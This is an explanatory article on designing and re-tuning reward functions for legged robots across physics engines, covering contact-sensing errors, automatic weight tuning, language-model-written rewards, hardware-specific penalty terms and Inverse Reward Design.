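PhysX, the engine behind NVIDIA's Isaac simulators, has had a different problem with contact forces. Robotic Systems Lab's maintainers warn that its contact force readings are unreliable when the simulation runs on a graphics card and the terrain is a triangle mesh, a surface made of triangles. Such surfaces are often used to train robots for stairs and rough ground. The maintainers suggest using force sensors instead, but only on the feet, because forces propagate through the sensors of connected body parts.

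However, NVIDIA's *PhysX Limitations* lists "articulation link force sensors" as deprecated because they gave incorrect or implausible values in many uses, and recommends contact force reports or joint forces instead. If the legged gym maintainers meant these sensors, their recommendation contradicts NVIDIA's.

Unreliable contact readings can badly distort the air-time term in Rudin and colleagues' reward. A step with 0.6 seconds in the air earns $2(0.6-0.5)=0.2$ when the foot lands. If a foot is standing firmly on a stair and the engine misses the contact for one control step, the reward code registers a liftoff and a landing 0.02 seconds later, and adds −0.96. This undeserved penalty nearly cancels the reward for one step of perfect speed tracking.

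Robotic Systems Lab's legged gym code filters foot contact readings because, according to a comment in the code, PhysX reports contacts on meshes unreliably. The filter treats a foot as touching the ground if either the current or the previous reading shows contact. This removes gaps in contact that last one reading, but not longer ones. It also makes each genuine swing appear one time step shorter, which lowers the reward for a landing by 0.04.

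The filter is a fix for one physics engine, but it is written into the reward's formula instead of its weights, so anyone who compared only the weights in two settings files would miss it. It is also easily carried over to another engine, because reward code often doesn't show which engine supplies its numbers. In LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, for example, the torque penalty reads the torques from a general simulator object, and the air-time term depends on the vertical contact force at each foot. An engineer can run the same lines on another engine without noticing that the forces now mean something slightly different.

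Contact detection errors can make collision penalties too low or too high. If the engine misses a contact, the robot can bang its knee without penalty, and if the engine reports a false one, a clean gait loses reward. The effect depends on the penalty's weight. One false collision subtracts 0.001 from the reward with the ANYmal paper's weight, but 1 with the weight in MushroomRL's A1 version, which is as much as perfect speed tracking adds in the same step.

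NVIDIA mentions reports that effective joint friction in PhysX differs between PGS and TGS, two methods the engine offers for computing contacts and joint constraints. Switching solvers could therefore raise the torque penalty for the same gait, much as extra joint damping does.

### When published weights don't seem to work

Practitioners complain that reward weights that worked for others fail for them, but their accounts seldom show that the simulator was responsible. In *[Question] How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, a user training a Unitree Go2 reports getting a bouncing gait without the air-time term and transferring it to the physical robot. With the term enabled, the simulated robot did not step at all. Neither raising the weight nor lowering the air-time threshold helped.

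The formula explains part of this. With a threshold of 0.5 seconds and a weight of 2, a short step of 0.2 seconds early in training scores −0.6, while never lifting a foot scores 0. Doubling the weight, the obvious fix, lowers the step's score to −1.2 and so discourages stepping even more. Lowering the threshold should have helped, but the user says it didn't, which suggests there is another cause.

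By contrast, MightyCrane, in *[Question] Why Good Bipedal Locomotion Performance on Rough Terrains on Issaclab*, asks why Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's newer framework, seems to get two-legged robots over stairs well when many papers that use Isaac Gym rely on very complex designs and reward scaling to do it. Both frameworks run on PhysX, so the explanation might be a change in default settings, terrain or training code. Neither user reports training with the same reward weights in both frameworks, which would be needed to find out.

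Comparing published lists of weights doesn't settle the question either. The *Parameter Tuning Guide*, a third party's notes on training the Unitree G1 humanoid in Isaac Lab, gives weights of 1 for speed tracking and 0.5 for turning, the same as for ANYmal in 2021. It also lists 0.5 for stepping left and right in a 0.8-second rhythm, 1 for lifting the feet 10 centimetres, and −10 for deviating from the target body height. If a MuJoCo version of the task had a large air-time weight instead of the rhythm term, the difference might reflect only the authors' preferences, since either term would encourage the robot to take proper steps.

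Even tasks with nearly the same name can differ this much. MuJoCo Playground's walker task multiplies a score for standing by a score for walking, and lets the episode continue after a fall. The walker task in Brax, another simulation package, adds forward speed and a survival bonus, subtracts an effort penalty, and ends the episode if the torso drops below 0.8 metres. Both are task design choices that could be made in either package.

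Reward weights also vary widely within a single engine. The Farama Foundation's examples of loading new robots into the Ant task set the control penalty's weight to 0.001 for ANYmal and 0.05 for the Unitree Go1, while the default for the ant is 0.5. A fiftyfold difference between two lists of weights is therefore weak evidence that the engines differ, unless the robot, formulas, control rate and reward scaling are all the same.

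### Moving between engines in 2026

Several papers from 2026 describe moving a robot from one physics engine to another, and most of the fixes they report don't change the reward weights. *SKooP* (2026) trains a legged robot in Isaac Gym, then tests it in MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia (the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed) to zero by default, but the same setting causes failure in MuJoCo. With a rotor inertia of 0.005 kg m² in MuJoCo, none of the reported runs failed, and errors in forward and sideways speed were similar in both engines, though the robot turned less accurately. An engineer who saw only the initial failure might have increased the stability penalties in the reward instead.

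*Around the World* (2026) traces a failure to how motor commands reach the physics engine. Its robot weighs 270 grams and has lower leg segments of about one gram. When the researchers sent torques directly to Isaac Gym, the engine held each torque over several solver iterations, which interacted with ground contacts differently from MuJoCo's single one-millisecond step. The researchers switched to sending target positions during training. They had also fed the same recorded motion through each engine's observation code, and the nearly identical outputs ruled out errors in ordering, scaling and angle conventions. This check didn't involve the reward, but anyboby's comparison for Ant and Humanoid applied the same idea to rewards.

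Another option is to stop using the original reward after the move. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) first trained a behaviour in Isaac Lab. It then trained a new policy in MuJoCo, whose model included the robot's closed-loop linkages in full, and rewarded that policy for matching the states of the learned behaviour. This avoids rebalancing speed against effort in the second engine, but any flaw in the first behaviour becomes part of the new policy's target.

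The evidence for Newton, a newer physics engine, comes from a robot arm. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) ran a mug-grasping policy trained on PhysX in Newton without further training. The researchers simplified the collision shapes of the fingers and mug handle for the test and standardised the lift after contact, so it mainly shows whether the arm can still approach and grip the handle. It provides little evidence about walking, where contact with the ground affects every step. Because the policy was not retrained, the test also can't show whether the old reward would produce the same behaviour if training started again in Newton.

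*PhySA* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test for walking. The researchers developed a reward for smoother humanoid motion in MuJoCo, then trained with it in Isaac, changing only the physics engine. Joint acceleration fell by 59.5% in their first MuJoCo run, but by an average of only 2.2% over three runs in Isaac. Multiplying the smoothness term by 50 or 60 didn't help, as the reductions were about 1% over five runs each. None of these results was statistically significant.

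When the researchers repeated the original experiment three times in MuJoCo, the reduction was only 7.2%, which wasn't significant either. So although the reward appears to have stopped working when the engine changed, the first run may have been lucky. In that case, there was little effect to lose, and re-tuning in Isaac could not have restored it.

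## How rewards are re-tuned by hand and by machine

Engineers usually re-tune rewards by hand, as *PhySA* did with its smoothness term, but software can also adjust the reward weights during training or write the whole reward function.

### Tuning by hand

To re-tune a reward by hand, an engineer watches the newly trained policy, on video or on the robot, and identifies a fault, such as a dragging foot. The engineer guesses which part of the reward allowed the fault, then changes a weight, or adds a term if no existing term measures the fault. The engineer then trains a new policy and repeats the process until the walk looks acceptable.

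Guessing the cause is the weak step. A robot may shake because the action-rate weight is too low, because someone halved the control step, or because the motor model is wrong, and raising the weight may reduce the shaking in all three cases. Checking only whether the shaking stops therefore can't show whether the diagnosis was right.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. Eight author teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. The sample is small and limited to cars, but the practice seems to be general. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of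 whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

A systematic search soon involves too many combinations of weights to try. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with a simulated agent that must obey up to three rules, such as staying out of lava. The researchers tried seven values for each penalty weight, which gave 7 combinations for one rule, 49 for two and 343 for three. With seven values each, the nine weights in ANYmal's published reward would give about 40 million combinations. Engineers therefore change one or two weights at a time and stay close to the reward they started with.

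Knox and colleagues object to trial and error on principle, because the reward defines the problem, and designers shouldn't change the problem to suit a particular solution. They also worry that the reward will work only under the conditions in which it was tuned. For example, they suspect that designers tune on short training runs and then train the final policy for longer, without having checked the reward at that length.

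Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a separate shaping reward that exists only to help learning, or may correct the main reward after realising that it measures the task wrongly. A simulator change seldom justifies correcting the main reward, because it doesn't change what counts as good walking. If the new simulator makes learning harder, the designer can adjust the reward temporarily to help. For cars, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

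A reward can also produce a presentable policy and still rank outcomes badly. Knox and colleagues used nine of the published driving rewards to score two imaginary trips, one in which the car never leaves its parking space and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. An engineer who only watches trained policies could easily miss this, because a trained policy shows the behaviour that training selected, not how the reward ranks the alternatives. However, Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these papers, and think trial and error may have removed them.

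### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward can fit one learning algorithm too closely. Their task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

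The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with a simple algorithm called Q-learning, changing only its settings. The rewards' rankings under different settings were almost unrelated, so how well a reward worked depended on the settings. The correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relation, was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. Agents trained with one of the rewards collected between 5,000 and 20,000 points over a whole training run with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

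They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. Only PPO and A2C, which are closely related, agreed noticeably (0.25). Random variation probably accounts for part of the disagreement, since each rank is based on ten training runs. But when they repeated the most extreme Q-learning cases 1,000 times, the differences remained.

The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with reinforcement learning experience had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried about four rewards each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid at least in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted by the researchers' definition. They had tried and dropped a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with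 the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. The definition is strict, because participants had to submit one combination of reward and algorithm, not a reward that works with all three.

Booth and colleagues varied the learner but not the simulator, and their grid has no physics, so their experiments can't show that rewards overfit to MuJoCo or PhysX. The experiments still matter for re-tuning because the learner and the simulator often change together. A new training framework may come with different algorithm settings, and an engineer who shortens the control step may also adjust the discount factor, which is one of the settings Booth and colleagues tested.

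The study tested different placements of food and water, which is the closest it comes to changing the simulator. The best policy was the right one under 25 of the 30 submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners. For example, one participant gave the agent 0.5 points for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. The agent scored more by fetching food when it was nearby, but when it was far away, the best policy was to stay hungry and keep drinking.

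Booth and colleagues found that experts wrote invalid rewards mainly because they overlooked how reward accumulates over time. Most of the experts (83%) set the four numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned the total reward the agent could collect. The survival bonus that taught Walker2d to balance without stepping forward has the same flaw.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the true problem and one as an adjustable aid to learning. An engineer can then re-tune the second after a simulator change and still judge the result by the first.

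### Weights that adjust themselves

Some methods set the weights automatically while the robot learns. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, propose one called ROGER. The engineer specifies a limit for each penalised quantity instead of a weight, for example 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of body roll. ROGER then computes the weights from how close the robot is to its limits:

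$$\Delta=\min\Big\{\sum_j\Big(\frac{\tilde R_j}{\tau_j}\Big)^2,\;1\Big\},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\Delta,\qquad \lambda_i=\Delta\,\frac{(\tilde R_i/\tau_i)^2}{\sum_j(\tilde R_j/\tau_j)^2}.$$

Here $\tilde R_i$ is an estimate of penalty $i$ that allows for random variation, $\tau_i$ is its limit, $\lambda_i$ is its weight, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the main reward, such as forward speed. The weights always add up to 1.

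Suppose the limits on roll and pitch are both 0.2 radians, and the estimates are 0.1 for roll and 0.05 for pitch. Roll is at half its limit and gets a weight of 0.25. Pitch is at a quarter of its limit and gets 0.06. Speed gets the remaining 0.69. If roll reaches 0.2, the weight on speed falls to zero and nearly all the weight goes to reducing roll. ROGER repeats this calculation at every time step, so the weights change within a single stride as the body sways. The software stores the main reward and the penalties separately and combines them with these weights when it updates the policy.

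Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong first tried ROGER on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped, with penalties on roll and pitch. After 500 episodes, the robot walked at 0.6 metres per second, as fast as a robot trained without penalties, which tilted by more than 30 degrees. The robot trained with ROGER exceeded a limit once in 50,000 time steps.

A carefully tuned fixed penalty led to only 3 violations in 25,000 steps, and CRPO, another automatic method, led to none. But with both methods the robot reached only about 0.3 metres per second, compared with 0.6 with ROGER. (The paper calls ROGER's result 50% better, although 0.6 is twice 0.3.) Good fixed penalty weights were also hard to find, because the robot often fell during training with low weights and walked slowly with high ones. ROGER was less sensitive to its settings, and the robot never fell when the researchers varied the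 limits between 0.1 and 0.3 radians.

They then trained a physical B1 from scratch, without a simulator. Each of five trials took almost an hour, and the robot never fell. By episode 250 it walked at 0.3 metres per second. The controller probably explains some of this success, because it generates rhythmic leg movements by design and held the robot's sideways hip joints still.

On the standard MuJoCo tasks, ROGER doubled the distance covered by Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from 46 to 92 metres, and reduced its average torque by 27%. Ant walked 10% farther, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and used 58% more torque. Its average torque of 0.39 was well below the motors' limit of 1, so ROGER gave torque little weight. An engineer who wants an efficient gait would have to set a lower limit.

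The theory behind ROGER assumes that the best policy incurs almost no penalty and that neither the robot's motion nor its learning changes abruptly. Hopper and Walker2d, which are less stable than the quadruped, could still fall during training. The researchers left out Humanoid because it didn't learn to walk properly with the settings they used for the other robots.

Limits are easier to carry over to a new simulator than weights, because a limit of 0.2 radians, unlike a weight of 0.05, means the same in any physics engine. ROGER would respond to heavier damping by raising the weight on torque, whereas the engineer in the earlier speed-against-effort example halved the effort weight to restore the old speed. If a gait needs 30% of the torque limit, ROGER gives torque a weight of 0.09, and if extra damping doubles the torque, the weight rises to 0.36. This protects the motors but may slow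 the robot.

However, ROGER depends on correct measurements. MuJoCo 2.0 falsely reported Ant's contact forces as zero, and with those readings ROGER would give a contact penalty no weight.

### Rewards written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated most of the manual loop with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. It gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the parts of the simulation code that list what the reward can measure, and GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards as Python code. Eureka then trained a policy on each reward, scored the policies with a separate evaluation metric, and returned the best reward to GPT-4 with a request for improved versions.

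GPT-4 received the score and a record of how each reward term had changed during training. A term that never changed, for instance, might need a new scale. Leaving out this record lowered the average score across nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, training 400 policies in all. An engineer who tests two dozen rewards a day, five days a week, would need more than three weeks to test that many.

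GPT-4 changed constants, rewrote formulas and added terms, as an engineer would. Ma and colleagues print an example for a robot hand that turns an object, in which the new reward includes an added "angular velocity penalty". The name sounds as if the term should discourage fast spinning. As printed, though, the penalty is largest just above a threshold speed of 0.5 and shrinks rapidly as the object spins faster, almost vanishing by 1.5. Reviewers of machine-written rewards therefore need to check the formulas as well as the names.

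Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which if anything put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka selected its rewards using the same score used in the comparison, whereas the human designers may also have cared about how the motion looked.

Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's run, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. With the revised reward, the humanoid ran slightly slower than with the best reward from the automatic search. But when the researchers showed videos of both to 20 people, a large majority preferred the slower run, which was also more stable.

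### Choosing the reward first and the physics afterwards

Eureka was not designed for physical robots. A simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors, so a search guided only by the task score tends to favour rewards without a torque penalty. To counter this, *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds safety instructions that tell GPT-4 to include reward terms for qualities such as stability and smoothness. It also has GPT-4 choose the domain randomisation.

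DrEureka chooses the reward first, by running the Eureka loop in the simulator's default physics and keeping the best reward and the policy trained on it. It then changes one simulator parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which this policy still succeeds. For a Unitree Go1 quadruped, this friction range was 0 to 10.

GPT-4 receives these ranges, selects which parameters to randomise, and usually narrows their ranges. In one case it kept only the lower half of the range for bounciness, because the task didn't involve bouncing. The researchers collected 16 such configurations and trained policies on each, always with the same reward.

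This reverses the usual order of re-tuning, in which the engineer changes the simulator and then adapts the reward to it. Ma and colleagues argue that the randomisation has to suit the reward, because with a given reward a robot may be unable to learn at all under some friction values. However, testing one parameter at a time can miss bad combinations. A policy that can handle a slippery floor and an extra five kilograms separately may still fail when they occur together.

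Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a physical Go1, which had to run along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | none | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | none | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | full tolerated ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
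| DrEureka | chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | chosen by GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

When GPT-4 wrote the reward without safety instructions, the robot didn't walk at all. With the DrEureka reward, it reached 1.21 metres per second. Both policies were trained without domain randomisation, so the reward probably made the difference. However, this comparison appears to involve only one reward from each method, and GPT-4 can write very different rewards from one search to the next, with or without safety instructions.

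With the human-designed randomisation, the robot trained on the DrEureka reward was hardly faster than the one trained on the human-designed reward (1.35 against 1.32). Most of the speed gain appeared only when GPT-4 also chose the randomisation. This fits the earlier argument that a reward's effect depends on the simulator, and it suggests that an engineer who tunes the reward and the randomisation separately may miss good combinations.

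The comparison with the human design favours DrEureka in two ways. The human reward trained the robot for a range of speeds, while GPT-4's task was to make it run at 2 metres per second. The researchers also found the best of the 16 configurations by testing them all on the physical robot, so the average of 1.66 is the fairer figure to compare with 1.32.

When the researchers gave GPT-4 the parameters without their tolerated ranges, 15 of 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Picking values at random from the ranges worked better, at 0.98 metres per second, but not as well as GPT-4's choices from the same ranges.

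Ma and colleagues also had the Go1 balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no one had yet designed a reward. The simulator couldn't reproduce the soft, bouncy ball accurately. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on a real ball for 15 seconds on average, with a loose strap to protect it from falls. It averaged 11 seconds in simulation, where the physics varied widely. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it balanced for more than four minutes.

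GPT-4 has since been superseded, so these results are a poor guide to how well a current model would choose rewards or physics. But a better model alone wouldn't remove the need for hardware tests, because DrEureka trains each policy under its own physical conditions. The policies' simulated scores therefore aren't comparable, and Ma and colleagues offer no method for choosing among the policies without testing them on the robot.

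## How one robot's hardware gets written into the reward

The faults that appear when an engineer tests a policy on a physical robot are often specific to that machine, such as a knee gear that breaks or a neck motor that overheats. A quick way to deal with such a fault is to add a penalty to the reward. The penalty then stays there, and may outlast both the robot and the simulator it was written for.

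### Three reasons for the same penalty

Some hardware-related reward terms express a preference that holds in any simulator, such as protecting the gearbox or keeping footsteps quiet. Others stand in for physics that the simulator lacks. Simulated motors usually don't heat up, and simulated gears don't wear or have backlash (free play between the teeth), so training discourages motions that cause these problems only if the reward penalizes them. A term can also work around a faulty simulated measurement, as the filter that Robotic Systems Lab applies to PhysX's contact readings does.

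The reason for a term determines what an engineer should do with it after a change.

| Reason for the term | After a change of robot | After a change of simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | keep the aim, but measure the limit again | keep it, after checking the simulated quantity |
| Stand-in for missing physics | fit it again | remove it if training now accounts for the effect |
| Workaround for a faulty measurement | keep it | remove it if the measurement is now correct |

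A list of reward weights shows how much each measured quantity counts, but not why. A high penalty on squared torque might reflect a taste for graceful movement, a motor that overheats, or a simulator that reported torques that were too low, leading the engineer to raise the weight to compensate. A term's name sometimes helps. The reward in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) has a "motor temperature" term with a weight of 2, next to speed tracking with a weight of 1. A reader can guess what the temperature term is for, but couldn't do the same for a term called "torque".

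A single reward term can also combine a preference with a fact about the hardware. A penalty on high torque can reflect a preference for keeping the gearbox intact, but the torque at which the penalty starts depends on how strong that gearbox is.

### A soccer robot's knees

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes using MuJoCo to train a small humanoid to play one-against-one soccer. The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 centimetres tall, cheap and fragile. Dynamic gaits and kicks often stressed its knees enough to break the gears. The researchers penalised peaks in knee torque above 5 newton-metres, and also rewarded an upright posture. The resulting policies rarely broke knee gears.

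The simulated motors can exert at most 4.1 newton-metres, so a torque above the threshold of 5 must come at least partly from an impact, and the penalty doesn't apply to ordinary effort. However, in their table of rewards, Haarnoja and colleagues describe the penalty as the magnitude of the knee torque, with a weight of 0.01 and no threshold. Under that formula, a steady 4 newton-metres in one knee would subtract 0.04 from the reward at each step, while walking at the robot's measured speed of 0.57 metres per second adds 0.057 through the forward-speed term. The table entry may just be an abbreviation, but someone who rebuilt the reward from it could penalise every hard push.

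The researchers recorded why the penalty exists. On a robot with stronger knee gears, the penalty could weaken kicks for no benefit. A different physics engine could also change which impacts are penalised. For example, a torque of 10 newton-metres lasting 10 milliseconds delivers the same angular impulse as 4 newton-metres lasting 25 milliseconds, but only the higher torque exceeds the threshold. If an engine with softer contacts spread the impact out in this way, the penalty would be zero even though the real knee would take the same blow.

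The upright reward stands in for falls that the simulator does not reproduce. Leaning forward made the simulated robot faster, but it often made the real one fall. The reward stays at its maximum up to a tilt of 11.5 degrees and drops to zero at about 23 degrees. In the final stage of training, a 17-degree lean lowers the reward by 0.01 per step, as much as the robot would gain by walking 0.1 metres per second faster. The final policy still leans forward. If the simulator reproduced the falls, they would discourage excessive leaning without the upright reward. On a robot that could lean safely, the reward might only reduce speed.

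Haarnoja and colleagues dealt with other faults without changing the reward. They added bumpers, replaced forearms that snagged on the robot's cables, and modified the hips to spread loads more evenly. The hip joints still came loose and needed regular maintenance. The simulated motors were ideal, but the real robot's behaviour was very sensitive to the battery's charge, so it could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time.

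### Noise, heat and a capped penalty

The reward for one Disney robot combines all three kinds of term. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) trained a walking robot version of the animated snowman in Isaac Sim. Hard footsteps made the character less believable, so they penalised sudden changes in each foot's vertical speed. This lowered the real robot's average sound level by 13.5 decibels. Disney would still want quiet steps if it changed the robot or the simulator.

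The researchers also capped this penalty, because the physics engine can produce large jumps in speed when it resolves a contact, and the resulting penalties could destabilise learning. Every impact hard enough to reach the cap receives the same penalty. In an engine without these jumps, the cap might be unnecessary and could hide real differences between impacts.

Heat required a stand-in. Olaf has a heavy head on a slim neck, with small motors under a costume. The researchers modelled the temperature $T$ of a neck motor as

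$$\frac{dT}{dt}=-\alpha\,(T-T_a)+\beta\,\tau^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the motor's torque, $T_a$ is the temperature of its surroundings, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast it cools and heats up. They fitted these numbers to 20 minutes of measurements. The penalty applies when the motor is heating too fast for how close it is to 80 °C. At 75 °C, its temperature may rise by about 1.6 degrees a second, and at 80 °C it may not rise at all.

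Without the penalty, the motor that tilts the head reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the researchers stopped the test. With it, the robot repeated the same motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute.

Müller and colleagues explain all three terms, and an engineer can also tell from the heat model what to measure again after a hardware change. The fitted $T_a$ is 44 °C, presumably because the costume and the enclosed motors trap heat. At that value, according to the model, a motor can hold about 1.9 newton-metres indefinitely without exceeding 80 °C. If a lighter costume lowered $T_a$ to 25 °C, the limit would rise to about 2.4 newton-metres. With a plain torque penalty, an engineer would have to find the new weight by trial and error.

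### Penalties that turned out to be about heat

In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) show that stand-ins can also go unnoticed among ordinary reward terms. They started from an existing reward for a Unitree Go2, a quadruped that shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. They fitted a model of heat flow between the motors and the body, then added a penalty on the temperatures the motors would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way.

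With this penalty in place, they dropped three older terms as redundant, none of which mentions temperature in its name. Two, on joint power and how evenly the joints share it, had been proxies for heat. The third concerned body height. The heat penalty already favoured a high body because straighter legs put less torque on the calf motors.

The robot trained on the older reward overheated after 19 minutes of carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second. With the new reward, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, even though the room was 4 degrees warmer. The researchers added one term and removed three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each change, but it does show that the old proxies gave poor protection on this robot.

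The heat penalty would still be useful even if the simulator computed motor temperatures perfectly. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heating warms a motor by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees in the long run. Training episodes are too short for the policy to learn from such slow changes. The penalty therefore compensates for the policy's short horizon as well as for physics missing from the simulator.

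The researchers also explain why they didn't penalise the variance of the predicted temperatures, which a policy could lower by heating the cool motors. For example, if two motors settle at 80 and 40 °C, the variance is 400. Heating the cooler motor to 70 °C reduces the variance to 25 but leaves the hotter one at 80 °C.

### Asimov's stance, ankles and motors

Menlo's *Reward Design* gives reasons for many of the terms used to train the legs of its Asimov humanoid. Several depend on the robot's build.

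| Term | Setting | Reason given | Possible effect on another robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot force | −0.0005 above about 350 N | less stomping, lower impact loads | penalises a heavy robot for standing |
| Body rotation and angular momentum | −0.08 and −0.03 | narrow stance | restricts harmless movement in a robot with a wide stance |
| Ankle tolerance | 0.2 for pitch, 0.12 for roll | small range of motion | leaves a more mobile ankle underused |
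| Air time | +0.5 | light legs suit dynamic steps | encourages tiring steps in a robot with heavy legs |

A 70-kilogram robot standing on one leg presses on the ground with about 690 newtons, nearly twice Asimov's limit. With the same limit, it would incur a penalty at every step, however gently it walked.

The terms for the narrow stance don't clearly belong to any one of the three categories. A correct simulated model has the same narrow stance, so training already includes the sideways falls it causes. The extra penalties may help learning, or provide a margin for differences between simulation and reality. Menlo explains the reason for them but doesn't say how large the weights would be for a wider robot.

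Another Asimov fault looked like a hardware problem. The robot vibrated when it started up. According to Menlo's *Deep Dive*, the real motor controllers were working properly, but their simulated versions had the wrong gains, the settings for how strongly a joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists motion. For a simple joint, the balance between the two is the damping ratio,

$$\zeta=\frac{K_d}{2\sqrt{K_p I}},$$

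where $K_p$ is the stiffness, $K_d$ the damping and $I$ the inertia. Below 1, the joint overshoots its target and swings back. Menlo now lists example values of 65 for stiffness and 5 for damping. With the hip motor's inertia of 0.096, and ignoring the leg's own mass, the ratio is about 1. If the damping were only 2, it would be 0.4, and the joint would overshoot by about 25%.

In simulation, the policy had learned to control joints that overshot. On the real robot, its corrections were too large, and each one triggered another. Menlo fixed this by correcting the simulation. A higher action-rate weight might also have stopped the shaking, but it would have compensated for the missing damping and might have made the robot sluggish once someone corrected the gains.

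Menlo concludes that changing the reward alone did not produce a policy that worked on the robot. A working policy required more accurate models of the motors and delays, and inputs that matched what the real sensors could provide. In another case, the simulated toes were tilted by mistake, and the policy stopped learning to recover its balance when it tipped forwards. This is the company's own account, without before-and-after measurements, so it can't show how much each fix contributed.

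### A reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

*Inverse Reward Design* gives formulas for reading such rewards as evidence of the true objective, limited to the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $w^*$ the true ones, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The paper assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

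where $\tilde\phi$ lists the average total of each reward term when a robot follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. In words, designers are more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training scores well on their true objective. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably they manage this, and a value of zero would mean that they choose at random.

Bayes' rule turns this into an estimate of the true objective:

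$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*).$$

Here $P(w^*)$ is the prior probability of each possible objective. The divisor $\tilde Z$ sums the exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so an objective gains nothing if every reward would satisfy it equally well.

The paper's main example is a robot that must reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. Its designer, Alice, chooses the weights on a map of dirt and grass, and doesn't think of lava. Since the robot never touches lava in training, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, so any weight on lava drops out of the formula. Alice's reward therefore provides no evidence about whether she would mind the robot driving through lava.

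A robot that takes her reward literally may do just that. The researchers instead had their robot consider many sets of weights that fit the evidence and plan for the worst of them. In simple test maps, it reliably went around the lava. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, but did less well when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target.

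Hardware-related reward terms have the same ambiguity. An engineer who wants to protect the OP3's knee gears and one who just prefers gentle kicks might write the same knee penalty. Their goals would lead to different rewards only on a robot with stronger knees, where the first engineer could drop the penalty and the second would keep it.

Another of the paper's experiments used two sensors that gave matching readings for every kind of ground in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot chose a target that both sensors read as a target. Similarly, torque and motor temperature can rise together on one robot but not on another with better cooling, and the original weights wouldn't show which of them the designer cared about.

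The method makes a robot plan for the worst, so the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The experiments used small grid maps, and the calculation requires solving many planning problems, which would take a lot of computation for a walking robot. The method also assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known quantities. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this assumption and requires only that the software can do Bayesian inference over the possible objectives.

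Ratner and colleagues extended the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward $\tilde w_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$, and the software looks for one objective that explains them all:

$$P(w^*\mid \tilde w_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\;\propto\;P(w^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w^*,\tilde M_i).$$

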